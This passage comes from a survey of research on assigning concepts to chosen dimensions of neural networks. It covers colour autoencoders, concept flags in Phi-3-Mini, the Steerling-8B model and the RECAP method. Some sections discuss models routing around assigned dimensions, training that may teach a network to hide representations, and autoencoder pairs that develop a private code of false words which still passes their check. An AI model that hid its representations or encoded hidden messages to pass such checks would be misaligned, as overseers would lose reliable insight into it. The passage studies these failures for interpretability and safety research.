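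Deletion permanently sets to zero every weight that writes to dimension 1 or reads from it. In the network without a reserved dimension, deletion removed red but damaged cyan just as much. The table gives the error for each colour after the intervention, from the notebooks *Experiment 2.4.1* and *Experiment 2.9.1*. Every error was 0.001 or less before the intervention.

| Colour | Suppression, dimension not reserved | Deletion, dimension not reserved | Deletion, dimension reserved |
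|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.143 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.124 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Cyan | 0.001 | 0.342 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Cyan is the opposite of red on the colour wheel, so the network had placed it near (−1, 0, 0, 0). Suppression acted only on activations with a positive component along the anchor, so it did not affect cyan. Deletion removes the whole dimension, including its negative half, leaving only a tiny part of a cyan activation in the other dimensions. Normalisation then stretches that remainder to length one, so it points in a more or less arbitrary direction. Deletion still raised cyan's error by 0.25 in a version that anchored red and constrained nothing else, so the colour wheel constraint did not cause the increase.

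With five dimensions and the repulsion terms, cyan no longer occupied red's dimension, and deletion left it intact. Deletion still impaired orange and pink, as it should if they are partly red. A safety team would have to decide whether it also wanted to impair related areas, such as the areas of chemistry next to a dangerous one.

The theoretical error for deletion is one third, the average if red turns into a random colour with each channel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The measured error of 0.343 is close to this, but that is weak evidence about what happened to red, because a decoder that always turned red into black would also have an error of exactly one third.

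Deletion also worked on a concept with two dimensions. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid hues to dimensions 1 and 2, then deleted both dimensions. Errors rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, but not for black, white and grey. This matters for circular concepts such as the days of the week, which a single anchor could not capture.

### The best of 60 runs

The network in the right-hand column of the table was chosen for its high selectivity, so it isn't typical. Fraser and Wielopolski define selectivity as the share of the variation in error that a colour's similarity to red explains. They excluded every run that another run matched or beat on all criteria, including the accuracy of the rebuilt colours, and chose the most selective of the remaining 22, which scored 0.98. The average over all 60 runs was 0.86. In the worst run, which scored 0.06, the damage from deletion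 had almost nothing to do with how red a colour was.

Suppression was much steadier, with an average of 0.95 and a range from 0.88 to 0.99, so a developer who only wants to steer can expect a result close to the published one. Getting that close with permanent deletion would require training many networks and keeping the best. That is easy when a run takes a minute and a half, as these did, but infeasible when pretraining takes 47 days, as it did for Olmo 3.

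Fraser has since reported on Manifund that the large differences between runs disappear if the developer specifies where the deleted concept should go. The result then no longer depends on how normalisation treats the remnant. If this holds in larger networks, the deletion step caused most of the variation between runs, and the training had placed the concept reliably.

### Anchoring in a small transformer

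An autoencoder with a five-number bottleneck is much simpler than a language model. In 2026 Fraser began testing the method in a small transformer, the kind of network used in current language models. The transformer learns to complete colour equations such as "red + blue = purple". Fraser labelled whole equations as containing red, rather than marking the specific token, because labels for real text would probably also apply to whole passages.

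Pulling every token of a labelled equation towards the anchor worked badly because other colours moved towards it along with red. Adding repulsion restored much of the separation. Fraser also replaced the average of the anchor losses across tokens with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on the token already closest to the anchor. If three tokens have losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, an average pulls on all of them, while a soft minimum acts mostly on the first. With this change, the pull settled on the red token automatically, whichever side of the plus sign it was on.

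The transformer's accuracy stayed essentially the same, and probes detected red where Fraser had assigned it. But he had not yet tested whether removing the anchored direction stops the model from completing equations with red in them. The transformer results so far show that a developer can choose where probes can detect a concept, but not that she can control the concept there.

### Concept flags in Phi-3-Mini

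In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) tested control in a real language model. They used Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and a 3,072-dimensional residual stream, and reserved 16 of those dimensions as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each concept got between one and four dimensions, the same ones at every layer. A flag should have a fixed positive value when the model's answer draws on its concept and zero otherwise.

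The training had two stages. In the first, Ye and Cui wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer, so that the network could learn to use them without having to work them out. In the second, they stopped supplying the values and added a position loss to the usual next-token loss:

position loss = average of (actual value − target value)² over all layers and flag dimensions

The coefficient of this term rose gradually, which shifted the emphasis of training from using the flags to producing them. For example, if a flag has two dimensions, each with a target of 2, and the network produces 1.5 and 2, that flag's average squared error is 0.125. Training could change all 3.8 billion parameters and used about 100 million tokens of text that other language models had written for this purpose.

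The labels recorded whether an answer needed knowledge of a concept, even if the word for it never appeared. For example, a text about the world's most popular pet would count as being about dogs. After training, the flags were reliable from layer 5 onwards but poor in the earliest layers, presumably because the network hadn't yet identified the text's topic.

To test whether the flags controlled the model's output, Ye and Cui overwrote them at every layer and asked the model for a funny story. Without intervention, it began a story about an inventor who translates birdsong. With the animal and dog flags on, it wrote about a mischievous dog. With the animal flag on and the dog flag off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With the animal, dog and programming flags on, it wrote about a dog that learned to code. The flags could also override the question. When asked for its favourite animal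 with the animal flag off and the food flag on, the model talked about cooking.

These examples are striking, but Ye and Cui describe the control as near-total without giving a success rate over a set of prompts, so nobody can compare their method with the steering methods that other researchers have scored on hundreds of requests. They also didn't check whether forcing a flag changes unrelated behaviour.

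Reserving dimensions had a cost. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Flag dimensions | Share of the residual stream | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11.04 | – |
| 16 | 0.5% | 11.16 | 1.1% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 12.04 | 9.1% |
| 128 | 4.2% | 12.22 | 10.7% |

Using 16 dimensions reduced the model's performance only slightly. The loss grew a lot from 16 to 64 dimensions but little from 64 to 128, so it isn't simply proportional to the number of dimensions. Some of it may come from training on synthetic text, since the baseline seems to be the model before any of this training. Comparing against a model trained on the same text without flags would have separated the effect of the text from that of assigning the dimensions.

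### Whether a model can bypass its assigned dimensions

A network could satisfy the position loss without using the flags in later computation. Phi-3-Mini already represented dogs and programming in its 3,056 other dimensions, so it could have written accurate flags and kept using its old representations. Koh and colleagues warned of the same problem for a concept predicted on a side branch. In the steering examples, however, overwriting the flags changed the story, so later computation uses them at least to some extent.

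They don't show that the flags are the only route. Ye and Cui trained linear probes to detect each concept from layer 10 activations. The probes used all 3,072 dimensions of the original model, but only the 3,056 unreserved dimensions of the trained one.

| Concept | Fall in points | Original model, all dimensions | Trained model, without the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 77.8% | 59.7% |
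| Dogs | 10.3 | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Animals | 9.8 | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 9.4 | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 4.3 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 10.4 | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no flag) | 1.6 | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for the concepts with flags and by 1.6 points for finance, the control concept. Training therefore seems to have weakened the old representations of the flagged concepts in particular, but it did not remove them. A probe without access to the flags could still detect programming 93 percent of the time, and a nonlinear probe might recover more.

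Ye and Cui attribute the weakening to efficiency, arguing that a second copy of information that is always available in one place is no use to a network with limited space, so training gradually reuses the space. This is plausible, but the first training stage might have produced the dependence on the flags without any shortage of space. The label describes the whole text, so a flag written in at the first word reveals what comes later. For example, a request for a funny story doesn't indicate that the training answer will be about a dog, but the flag does, so a network predicts the answer better by relying on the flag than on the prompt. This would also explain why the flags override the question. The obvious way to distinguish the two explanations would be to skip the first stage, but Ye and Cui report no such run.

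The colour autoencoder offered much less room for a bypass because its decoder receives only four or five numbers. A transformer has no such bottleneck. If a developer removes a concept at one layer, a later layer may recompute it from other dimensions, or attention may retrieve it from an earlier token where the concept appears. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a 2026 summary of the colour work, lists both routes as open questions. Overwriting the flags at every layer, as Ye and Cui did, prevents the network from restoring the flags themselves but does not affect what it encodes elsewhere.

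Another worry is that training on internal representations teaches a network to hide them. According to the same summary, anchoring avoids this because it never penalises the network for representing a concept, only encourages it to do so in a chosen place, and the interventions come after training. That is a fair answer for the method as tested, but it would no longer apply if a developer kept training the network with the concept suppressed, because the task loss would then reward any representation that escapes the suppression.

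Switching a flag off also doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. With its dog flag at zero, Phi-3-Mini writes as if dogs were irrelevant, but its weights still contain information about dogs. Anyone with those weights can leave the flags alone or set them to other values, and a published list of the 16 dimensions would make that easier. Deletion in the colour network goes further, but it may also leave traces. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that deleted colours could have unusually short activations before normalisation, from which an attacker could learn which inputs the developer had targeted.

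### No safety concepts and no later fine-tuning

Neither design has been tested on a safety concept such as refusal, deception or dangerous knowledge. The colour network represents only colours, and the Phi-3 flags cover pets, food and programming. Colours have exact labels and a known geometry, and it is clear whether a text draws on knowledge of dogs. Labels for deception would be harder to obtain and more often wrong, because deception depends on what the writer knew and intended. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that concepts with more complicated shapes may need a larger share of labelled examples. Fraser plans to try sentiment, formality and refusal in a small language model, and names sycophancy as the leading candidate for a real safety target.

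The published experiments also didn't include fine-tuning the controlled models afterwards. They therefore don't test the hope, stated in an earlier project plan, *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, that deleting a reserved dimension would make the lost ability hard to restore.

There is some reason to expect the deleted dimension to stay empty. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, and the gradient for each set is proportional to something that the other set has made zero, so ordinary gradient descent would leave both unchanged. But the network doesn't need that dimension to represent red. The first colour network represented every colour in four dimensions, and the second still has four after the deletion, so fine-tuning on red examples could probably teach it red again. An inspector would then find the deletion intact in a network that had recovered the concept, much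 as Glass and colleagues found their refusal edits intact in models that refused again.

The Phi-3 flags face a different risk, because ordinary fine-tuning without the position loss doesn't directly reward accurate flags. The flags might last because later layers rely on them, or the network might return to the representations that the probes could still detect. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on unrelated text, then measure the flags' accuracy and repeat the steering.

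### The case for setting structure early

Fraser and Wielopolski's argument for acting early rests on research into critical periods, the stages in which an animal must receive certain input for a skill to develop normally. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in artificial networks. A temporary defect in the input during training could cause lasting damage, and the amount of damage depended on when the defect began, how long it lasted and how large the network was. The researchers also estimated how much information the weights held about the task, which rose quickly at first and then fell. After that, the network was less able to redistribute what it had learned.

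*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced the effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Early damage to one input pathway affected the learning of every feature, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. These networks have neither biological chemistry nor the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network, so neither can be the cause.

These results show that bad input early in training can do lasting harm, but the case for anchoring depends on a different claim, that a structure set early is better or more durable than the same structure added late. The Phi-3-Mini result is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. The model had finished its original training and already represented dogs and programming, so Ye and Cui were giving existing concepts a new location. This is closer to editing a finished model than to shaping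 one as it learns. Even so, training on 100 million tokens was enough to make the model write the flags and depend on them. What remained outside the flags may be there because the flags were added late, but testing this would require a model that had flags from the beginning.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on timing. It varied when safety-related text entered the training data and measured the model's representations, though it did not assign concepts to dimensions. Introducing the text from the start gave the cleanest linear separation between safe and unsafe content, especially when the harmful text was tagged. However, starting 20 to 60 percent of the way through training could make the model more robust, including against jailbreaks. One proposed reason is that early safety training competes with the learning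 of basic representations and leaves the model with shallow rules.

The comparison is confounded because models that started earlier also saw more safety data, although that should have favoured the early start. It still suggests that the training schedule with the tidiest representations does not necessarily produce the safest behaviour. A similar experiment for assigned dimensions would anchor the same concept at several points in one model's training, then compare how well deletion works and how long it lasts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the nearest full-scale example, a model that learns a direction for each named concept as part of its architecture.

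## Steerling-8B: a language model trained through named concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters, built by the company Guide Labs. Before it outputs a word, it splits its final activation into a sum of concepts, about 33,000 of which were named before training began. Unlike Fraser and Wielopolski, who used geometric losses, Guide Labs did not pick the concepts' directions in advance.

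Guide Labs released Steerling-8B's weights in February 2026 and its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. The company calls the model inherently interpretable, meaning that the quantities that explain an output are part of the computation that produced it. All measurements below come from Guide Labs, but others can use the public weights to repeat many of the tests.

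### How Atlas produced the concepts

Koh and colleagues' x-ray grader needed labels for ten clinical variables. A general language model needs them for almost anything people write about, so Guide Labs built an automated labeling pipeline called Atlas.

Atlas began with 6.6 million documents, split into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens (256 for mathematics and code). Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, producing 14 million distinct tags. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral scored each group for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. Mistral named the rest, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. Guide Labs then trained a smaller network, the annotator, to predict the labels and ran it over the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

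The library has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 are topics, 80 are tones, 38 are references to demographic groups, and 8 concern alignment. Mathematical analysis, geometry and algebra alone account for more than 3,700. A developer can learn much more from these labels about a text's subject than about why the model wrote it.

The labels contain many errors. Mistral rated each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5, where 2 ("weakly present") or higher counts as a success. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50, and the annotator's predictions, averaged 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from those predictions. Mistral was grading labels based on its own tags, but people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

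Guide Labs tested separately whether the concept names make sense to people. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's chunks and tried to name the concept. Across 100 concepts, they judged 55 percent of the word lists recognisable and 17 percent incoherent. For 34 of these concepts, raters who didn't know where each name came from gave Mistral's names 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The names therefore suit the words in the labelled text fairly well, but these results don't show whether the trained network's activation for a concept follows the same idea.

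### A backbone that fills in blanks

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which is trained to restore random tokens that have been replaced with a blank called the mask. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and repeatedly fills in the position where its prediction is most confident until the block is full, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right. Each position can use information from anywhere in its own block and from earlier blocks, but not from later ones.

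Guide Labs chose this design partly because concepts often span a phrase and partly because the model learns in training to treat the mask as missing information. The company measures how much an input word matters by moving that word's vector in small steps from the mask to the real word and adding up the effect on the output. Training included masks and real words but not the blends between them, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* goes too far when it describes the whole path as lying within the training distribution.

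The concept layer itself doesn't need diffusion. Guide Labs also tested it on ordinary next-token models.

### An exact sum, and what makes it exact

After 32 layers, the backbone produces an activation h for each position. In an ordinary model, the output layer takes the dot product of h with a vector W for each possible token. The result is the token's score, or logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Steerling-8B first passes h through a concept module, which writes it as three parts:

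h = known + unknown + residual

The known part is a weighted sum over the named concepts. Each has a learned direction K and an activation k between 0 and 1:

known = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

The unknown part has the same form but uses 101,196 concepts without labels, which the network develops during training. The residual is whatever remains of h. Because the output layer is linear, a token's score splits in the same way:

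score = known·W + unknown·W + residual·W

Take a model with two-number activations and suppose that the token "lease" has W = (1, 2).

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord law: 0.9 × (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 3.6 |
| Formal tone: 0.5 × (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | −1.0 |
| Unknown concepts | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| Total | (2.5, 1.0) | 4.5 |

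The split would be exact for any set of concepts, including meaningless ones. If the network failed to detect tenant-landlord law and gave it an activation of zero, the residual would grow to (2.0, 1.0) and contribute 4.0, and the score would still be 4.5. The technical report notes in an appendix that the output layer receives h itself as long as the residual is included. The equation therefore can't show whether the model relies on its named concepts, and only training can make it do so.

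### How training makes the concepts matter

The training objective adds three auxiliary losses to the usual loss for predicting words, all with a weight of 1:

total loss = word loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The concept loss compares the known activations with Atlas's labels. A label covers a whole chunk without marking the relevant words, so the loss combines the activations at the masked positions into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

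chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k at position 1) × (1 − k at position 2) × …

For three positions with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.784. If the chunk has the label, the loss is the negative logarithm of that number. If it doesn't, the loss treats the concept as absent, so any label the annotator missed trains the model to switch off a concept that is present in the chunk.

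The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match whatever the labelled concepts leave unexplained in h. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown part doesn't duplicate the named concepts. Both losses adjust only the unknown part.

Two further training measures encourage the model to use its concepts. The first randomly drops the residual, so the model must predict from the concepts alone. The second, called teacher forcing, gives the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the network's own concept predictions. During pretraining, the share of steps that used teacher forcing for the known concepts fell from 100% to 50%.

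Pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 320 processors, and Guide Labs diagnosed several faults only after pretraining had finished. The training schedule had gradually masked more of the text, up to about 80 percent, and this hurt the model's knowledge. The model scored 29.8 on MMLU, not far above guessing. It also responded poorly to steering. For about a third of the concepts tested, adding the concept's direction at any strength left the concept's activation near zero.

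The company corrected much of this with another 150 billion tokens of mid-training, which raised MMLU to 46.4. It also limited each prediction to the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones.

### The cost in capability

To find out whether the penalty for adding the concept module grows with scale, Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion models with and without it, from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The listed compute budgets for the models with concepts run from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of only 31, although Guide Labs describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. The range is much wider only if it includes Steerling-8B, which took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train.

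Within the tested range, loss fell slightly faster with added compute when models had the concept module. Ten times more compute reduced the loss of next-token models by about 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. Guide Labs attributes the steeper fall to the fixed size of the concept library, which puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. The library makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

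The company concludes from these fits that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset to scaling. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* had earlier called it a "fixed tax". The data suggest that the offset doesn't grow over this range. They don't establish its size at 8 billion parameters, because Guide Labs did not train a model of that size on the same data without the concept module. Instead, it compared Steerling-8B with a prediction from its smaller concept models. The actual loss was 2.72 nats and the predicted loss was 2.61, so perplexity was about 12 percent higher than predicted.

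The table shows average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B and for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2023 to 2025. Other developers' models also differ from Steerling-8B in data, design and training budget, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Range of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
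| After instruction tuning, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

The Steerling-8B base model scored about 10 percent below the average of the other base models, which is respectable given that they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs bases its headline claim on this comparison. After instruction tuning, the shortfall was 26 percent. Weaker post-training may explain some of the difference, since Guide Labs applied only supervised fine-tuning.

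### Did the concept measures hold up?

Guide Labs tracked four measures of interpretability. Two were the concept and independence losses. The third, contribution, is the share of a score's magnitude that comes from known and unknown concepts together. The fourth, alignment, is Mistral's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept's direction favours match the concept's name. All four improved with compute in the scaling experiments. Larger models mainly improved the two losses, and longer training mainly improved alignment.

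The predictions in the table come from two ways of extrapolating the small diffusion models to Steerling-8B. They apply to the model after mid-training.

| Measure | Better | Predicted | After pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 0.62 or 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Contribution | Higher | 0.84 or 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
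| Alignment | Higher | 3.97 or 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has about eight labels, as in the annotator's test data, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts in new text. However, this AUC measures agreement with Atlas-style labels, so it also rewards the model for reproducing wrong labels.

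Contribution rose at each stage, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the "lease" example, all concepts together account for 91 percent of the total magnitude, and named concepts for 58 percent. Guide Labs does not publish this breakdown for its summary measures, so most of Steerling-8B's 88 or 89 percent could come from unnamed concepts.

The separation between known and unknown concepts did not last through post-training. After Guide Labs added a second penalty, mid-training reduced the independence loss by 19 percent, but post-training then raised it by 85 percent, to a level worse than either prediction. The company suggests that the loss rose because an assistant's answers express different concepts from the user's messages, unlike neighbouring passages in ordinary text, but it has not tested this explanation. The loss also grows with the size of the activations and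 the number of masked tokens, so comparisons between different kinds of data are rough.

These results are limited evidence of durability because Guide Labs kept all three auxiliary losses during post-training and had the annotator label the fine-tuning data with concepts. A customer who fine-tuned the public weights in the ordinary way would do neither. The model therefore has not been tested in the way that led Glass and colleagues to find that a behaviour could change while an edit stayed in the weights. Guide Labs also has not reported how reinforcement learning affects the measures.

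### Steering towards a concept

Once trained, Steerling-8B contains a direction for each named concept, so nobody has to collect contrasting prompts to find one. To strengthen a concept, Guide Labs adds its direction to the activations in the later layers, at the positions that are still masked.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Mistral scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The average concept score was still below 1, the level that Guide Labs' later scoring instructions describe as weak or indirect.

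The technical report tests 72 concepts, comparing steering with putting each concept's name and description in the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
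| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. Even after mid-training, the combined score for steering was slightly below the earlier model's score with prompting. Guide Labs did not report a prompting score for the mid-trained model, which would have been the fairer comparison.

Part of the improvement came from training the model to respond to steering. In four short phases of mid-training, Guide Labs added concept directions to the model's activations and rewarded it for activating the matching concept and favouring words associated with that concept. In a trial, adding these phases raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244 but raised the quality score from 0.989 to 1.139. General benchmark scores barely changed.

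The need for this extra training weakens one of Guide Labs' main arguments for its steering directions, which is that Steerling-8B already uses them to make predictions, unlike directions that researchers estimate from finished models. Many of Steerling-8B's directions did not steer the model reliably until Guide Labs trained them for that purpose. The model uses these directions at its output layer, and adding the same vector several layers earlier is a different intervention.

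### Suppressing a concept

Nguyen also demonstrated suppressing a concept, by setting the activation for "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" to zero on a prompt about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit. In the earlier example, this would cut the score for "lease" from 4.5 to 0.9 if the residual stayed fixed. If the model recalculated the residual, the score would return to 4.5. Nguyen's quantitative test covered only adding concepts, so it didn't measure how often suppression succeeds.

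The technical report describes another method, which combines a push away from the concept in earlier layers with a direct penalty on the words that its direction favours:

new score = old score − s × max(0, W·e)

Here e is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, and s is the strength. Without the maximum, subtraction would also raise the score of any word pointing the other way. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic publishing without the maximum, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Penalizing the words associated with a concept may still leave the idea intact if the model can express it in other words.

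### The safety audit

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applied these tools to harmful requests. The company first looked at the concepts behind harmful outputs and searched the training data for similar passages. It described these passages as the sources of the outputs, but in its later technical report it claimed only that they were similar. The search can't show that removing a passage would have changed the output.

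The company then tried two remedies. One suppresses selected concepts that were active in a harmful answer. The other copies the pattern of concept activations from a refusal onto a new request. When asked how to make an explosive from household materials, the unsteered model listed possible materials, but with the copied pattern it only refused.

The remedies reduced the share of harmful responses from 80 to 29 percent on harmful prompts from the WildGuard dataset about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Guide Labs reports that this result was better than that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

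This is a large effect, but Guide Labs left out the information a developer would need most. It did not list the suppressed concepts or say who or what judged the responses to be harmful. It also did not report text quality or how often the steered model refused harmless requests. A model that answered every prompt with the same refusal would score zero percent on this test. The steered and fine-tuned models also started from different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. The company says that it has only begun to test reliability and that success depends on the quality of the concepts.

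### What the concepts explain, and what they leave out

The concept module sits after all 32 layers of the backbone. It can split the score for "lease" into contributions, but it can't show how the network came to activate the tenant-landlord law concept. If the model were to mislead a user about a contract, the computation leading it to do so would take place in the backbone, and the output layer might show only legal topics and a formal tone.

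Guide Labs accepts this limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a score, and disclaims understanding every neuron or attention head. By that definition, the claim about the output layer's arithmetic is correct, but it is much narrower than the phrase "interpretable language model" suggests.

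A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The steering results partly answer this, since adding a concept's direction changes the text. But adding a direction that raises the scores of legal words will produce more legal words whether or not the model relied on that direction before. A better test would be to remove a named concept on ordinary text, hold the residual fixed, and compare the damage with that from removing a random vector of the same size.

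The nearest published test removed the residual instead. Guide Labs found that this had little effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the known and unknown concepts together carry most of the information needed for those tasks. Training without a residual did much more harm. A model of about 1.5 billion parameters trained this way reached only about 31 percent accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 36 percent with the residual, so Guide Labs kept the residual.

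The unknown concepts are a larger gap in the explanation. They make up three-quarters of the concepts, and the reconstruction loss trains them to represent whatever the labels miss, which could include safety-relevant concepts that Atlas left out. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how the company works out what an unknown concept means after training, by looking at the words its direction promotes most strongly. This is useful, but the design was supposed to replace this kind of after-the-fact interpretation.

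The concepts also overlap more than Guide Labs implies when it argues that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction. An activation has only 4,096 dimensions, too few for 33,732 directions at right angles. To save parameters, the company also built the 101,196 unknown directions from a shared set of 256. Most of them must overlap, so one concept's contribution may depend on how the network weights the concepts that overlap with it.

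### Named concepts can carry unnamed information

A known concept may also encode information that its name doesn't cover. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender.

The loss does little to prevent this. Suppose that the activation for sports is 0.9 in passages about men's sport and 0.6 in passages about women's, both of which would count as detecting sports. Lowering the activation from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the loss for that concept by 0.41, but averaging over 33,732 concepts shrinks the penalty to about 0.00001. A tiny improvement in predicting words would outweigh it. The split of the score would remain exact, and changing the activation would still have the predicted effect on the score, but the name "sports" would not fully describe what the developer was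 changing.

Guide Labs' main defence is teacher forcing. When the output layer receives concepts from the labels, the network can't use the concept activations to pass on other information. In a trial with a smaller model, alignment was about 2.6 when teacher forcing fell to zero during pretraining and about 3.7 when it stayed at half.

But Guide Labs phased out teacher forcing for the known concepts during mid-training and left it off during post-training, because a deployed model has no labels. Alignment did not fall afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but alignment measures only which words a concept's direction favours. Leakage occurs in how strongly the concept is active from one text to the next, and none of the four measures would detect it. An outsider with the weights could test for leakage by training an independent probe to predict gender from the activation for sports, using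 only passages that Atlas labels as sports.

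## Training a model so that probes can read it

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) presents RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), a method that trains a language model to keep chosen content readable in its activations. The test of success is whether a separate probe, which took no part in the training, can read that content. A RECAP model only has to store the content where a linear probe can find it. Unlike Steerling-8B, it doesn't have to route its predictions through that content.

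### Explanations that pass their test without being true

Dingeto developed RECAP in response to a problem with natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced to describe activations in words. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a text description. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so it requires no labelled data.

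An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that every statement in the description is true. Dingeto took a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time in its descriptions, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84, but changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing a description left the score at 0.75, while masking its content words cut it to 0.04. The score therefore reflected the general topic much more than the particular facts. The 2 percent is a lower bound, because the method also missed information that the activations were known to contain.

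Dingeto trained small networks on artificial stories, where the right answer is always known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word made the reconstruction worse, so the verbaliser and reconstructor had come to use false words as a private code. Such codes appeared in all five runs, but a separately trained reconstructor got little use out of them.

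### The RECAP objective

Dingeto's solution changes the model that produces the activations and leaves the autoencoder's design alone. During training, small linear predictors called heads read the activation h at one layer and try to predict the chosen content y:

total loss = next-token loss + w × head loss(h, y)

The head loss is an auxiliary loss with coefficient w. Its gradient passes into the network's weights, so training changes the activations as well as the heads. In the story experiments, y was the name, place and object. In ordinary text, y recorded which words from a fixed list had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which listed word was eight tokens back. A program can compute these targets from the text.

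The heads' scores are not a reliable test of the training, because the heads and the network change together to reduce the same loss. A low loss may show only that the two have adapted to each other, as the verbaliser and reconstructor did, or that the heads have found a shortcut. Dingeto therefore ignores these scores and, after training, fits a new linear probe on one part of the held-out data and tests it on another.

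Each artificial story mentioned the name, place and object before the position where the probe reads, and the activity and ending after it. In all five runs, new probes read the chosen content perfectly, and the next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats, or about 0.1 percent in perplexity. As expected, the heads could not predict the activity or ending, since these came later in the story.

Verbalisers trained on these networks named the person, place and object correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. But the verbalisers still made up the activities and endings. Of 800 claims about these, 706 were false, about as many as guessing among eight options would produce.

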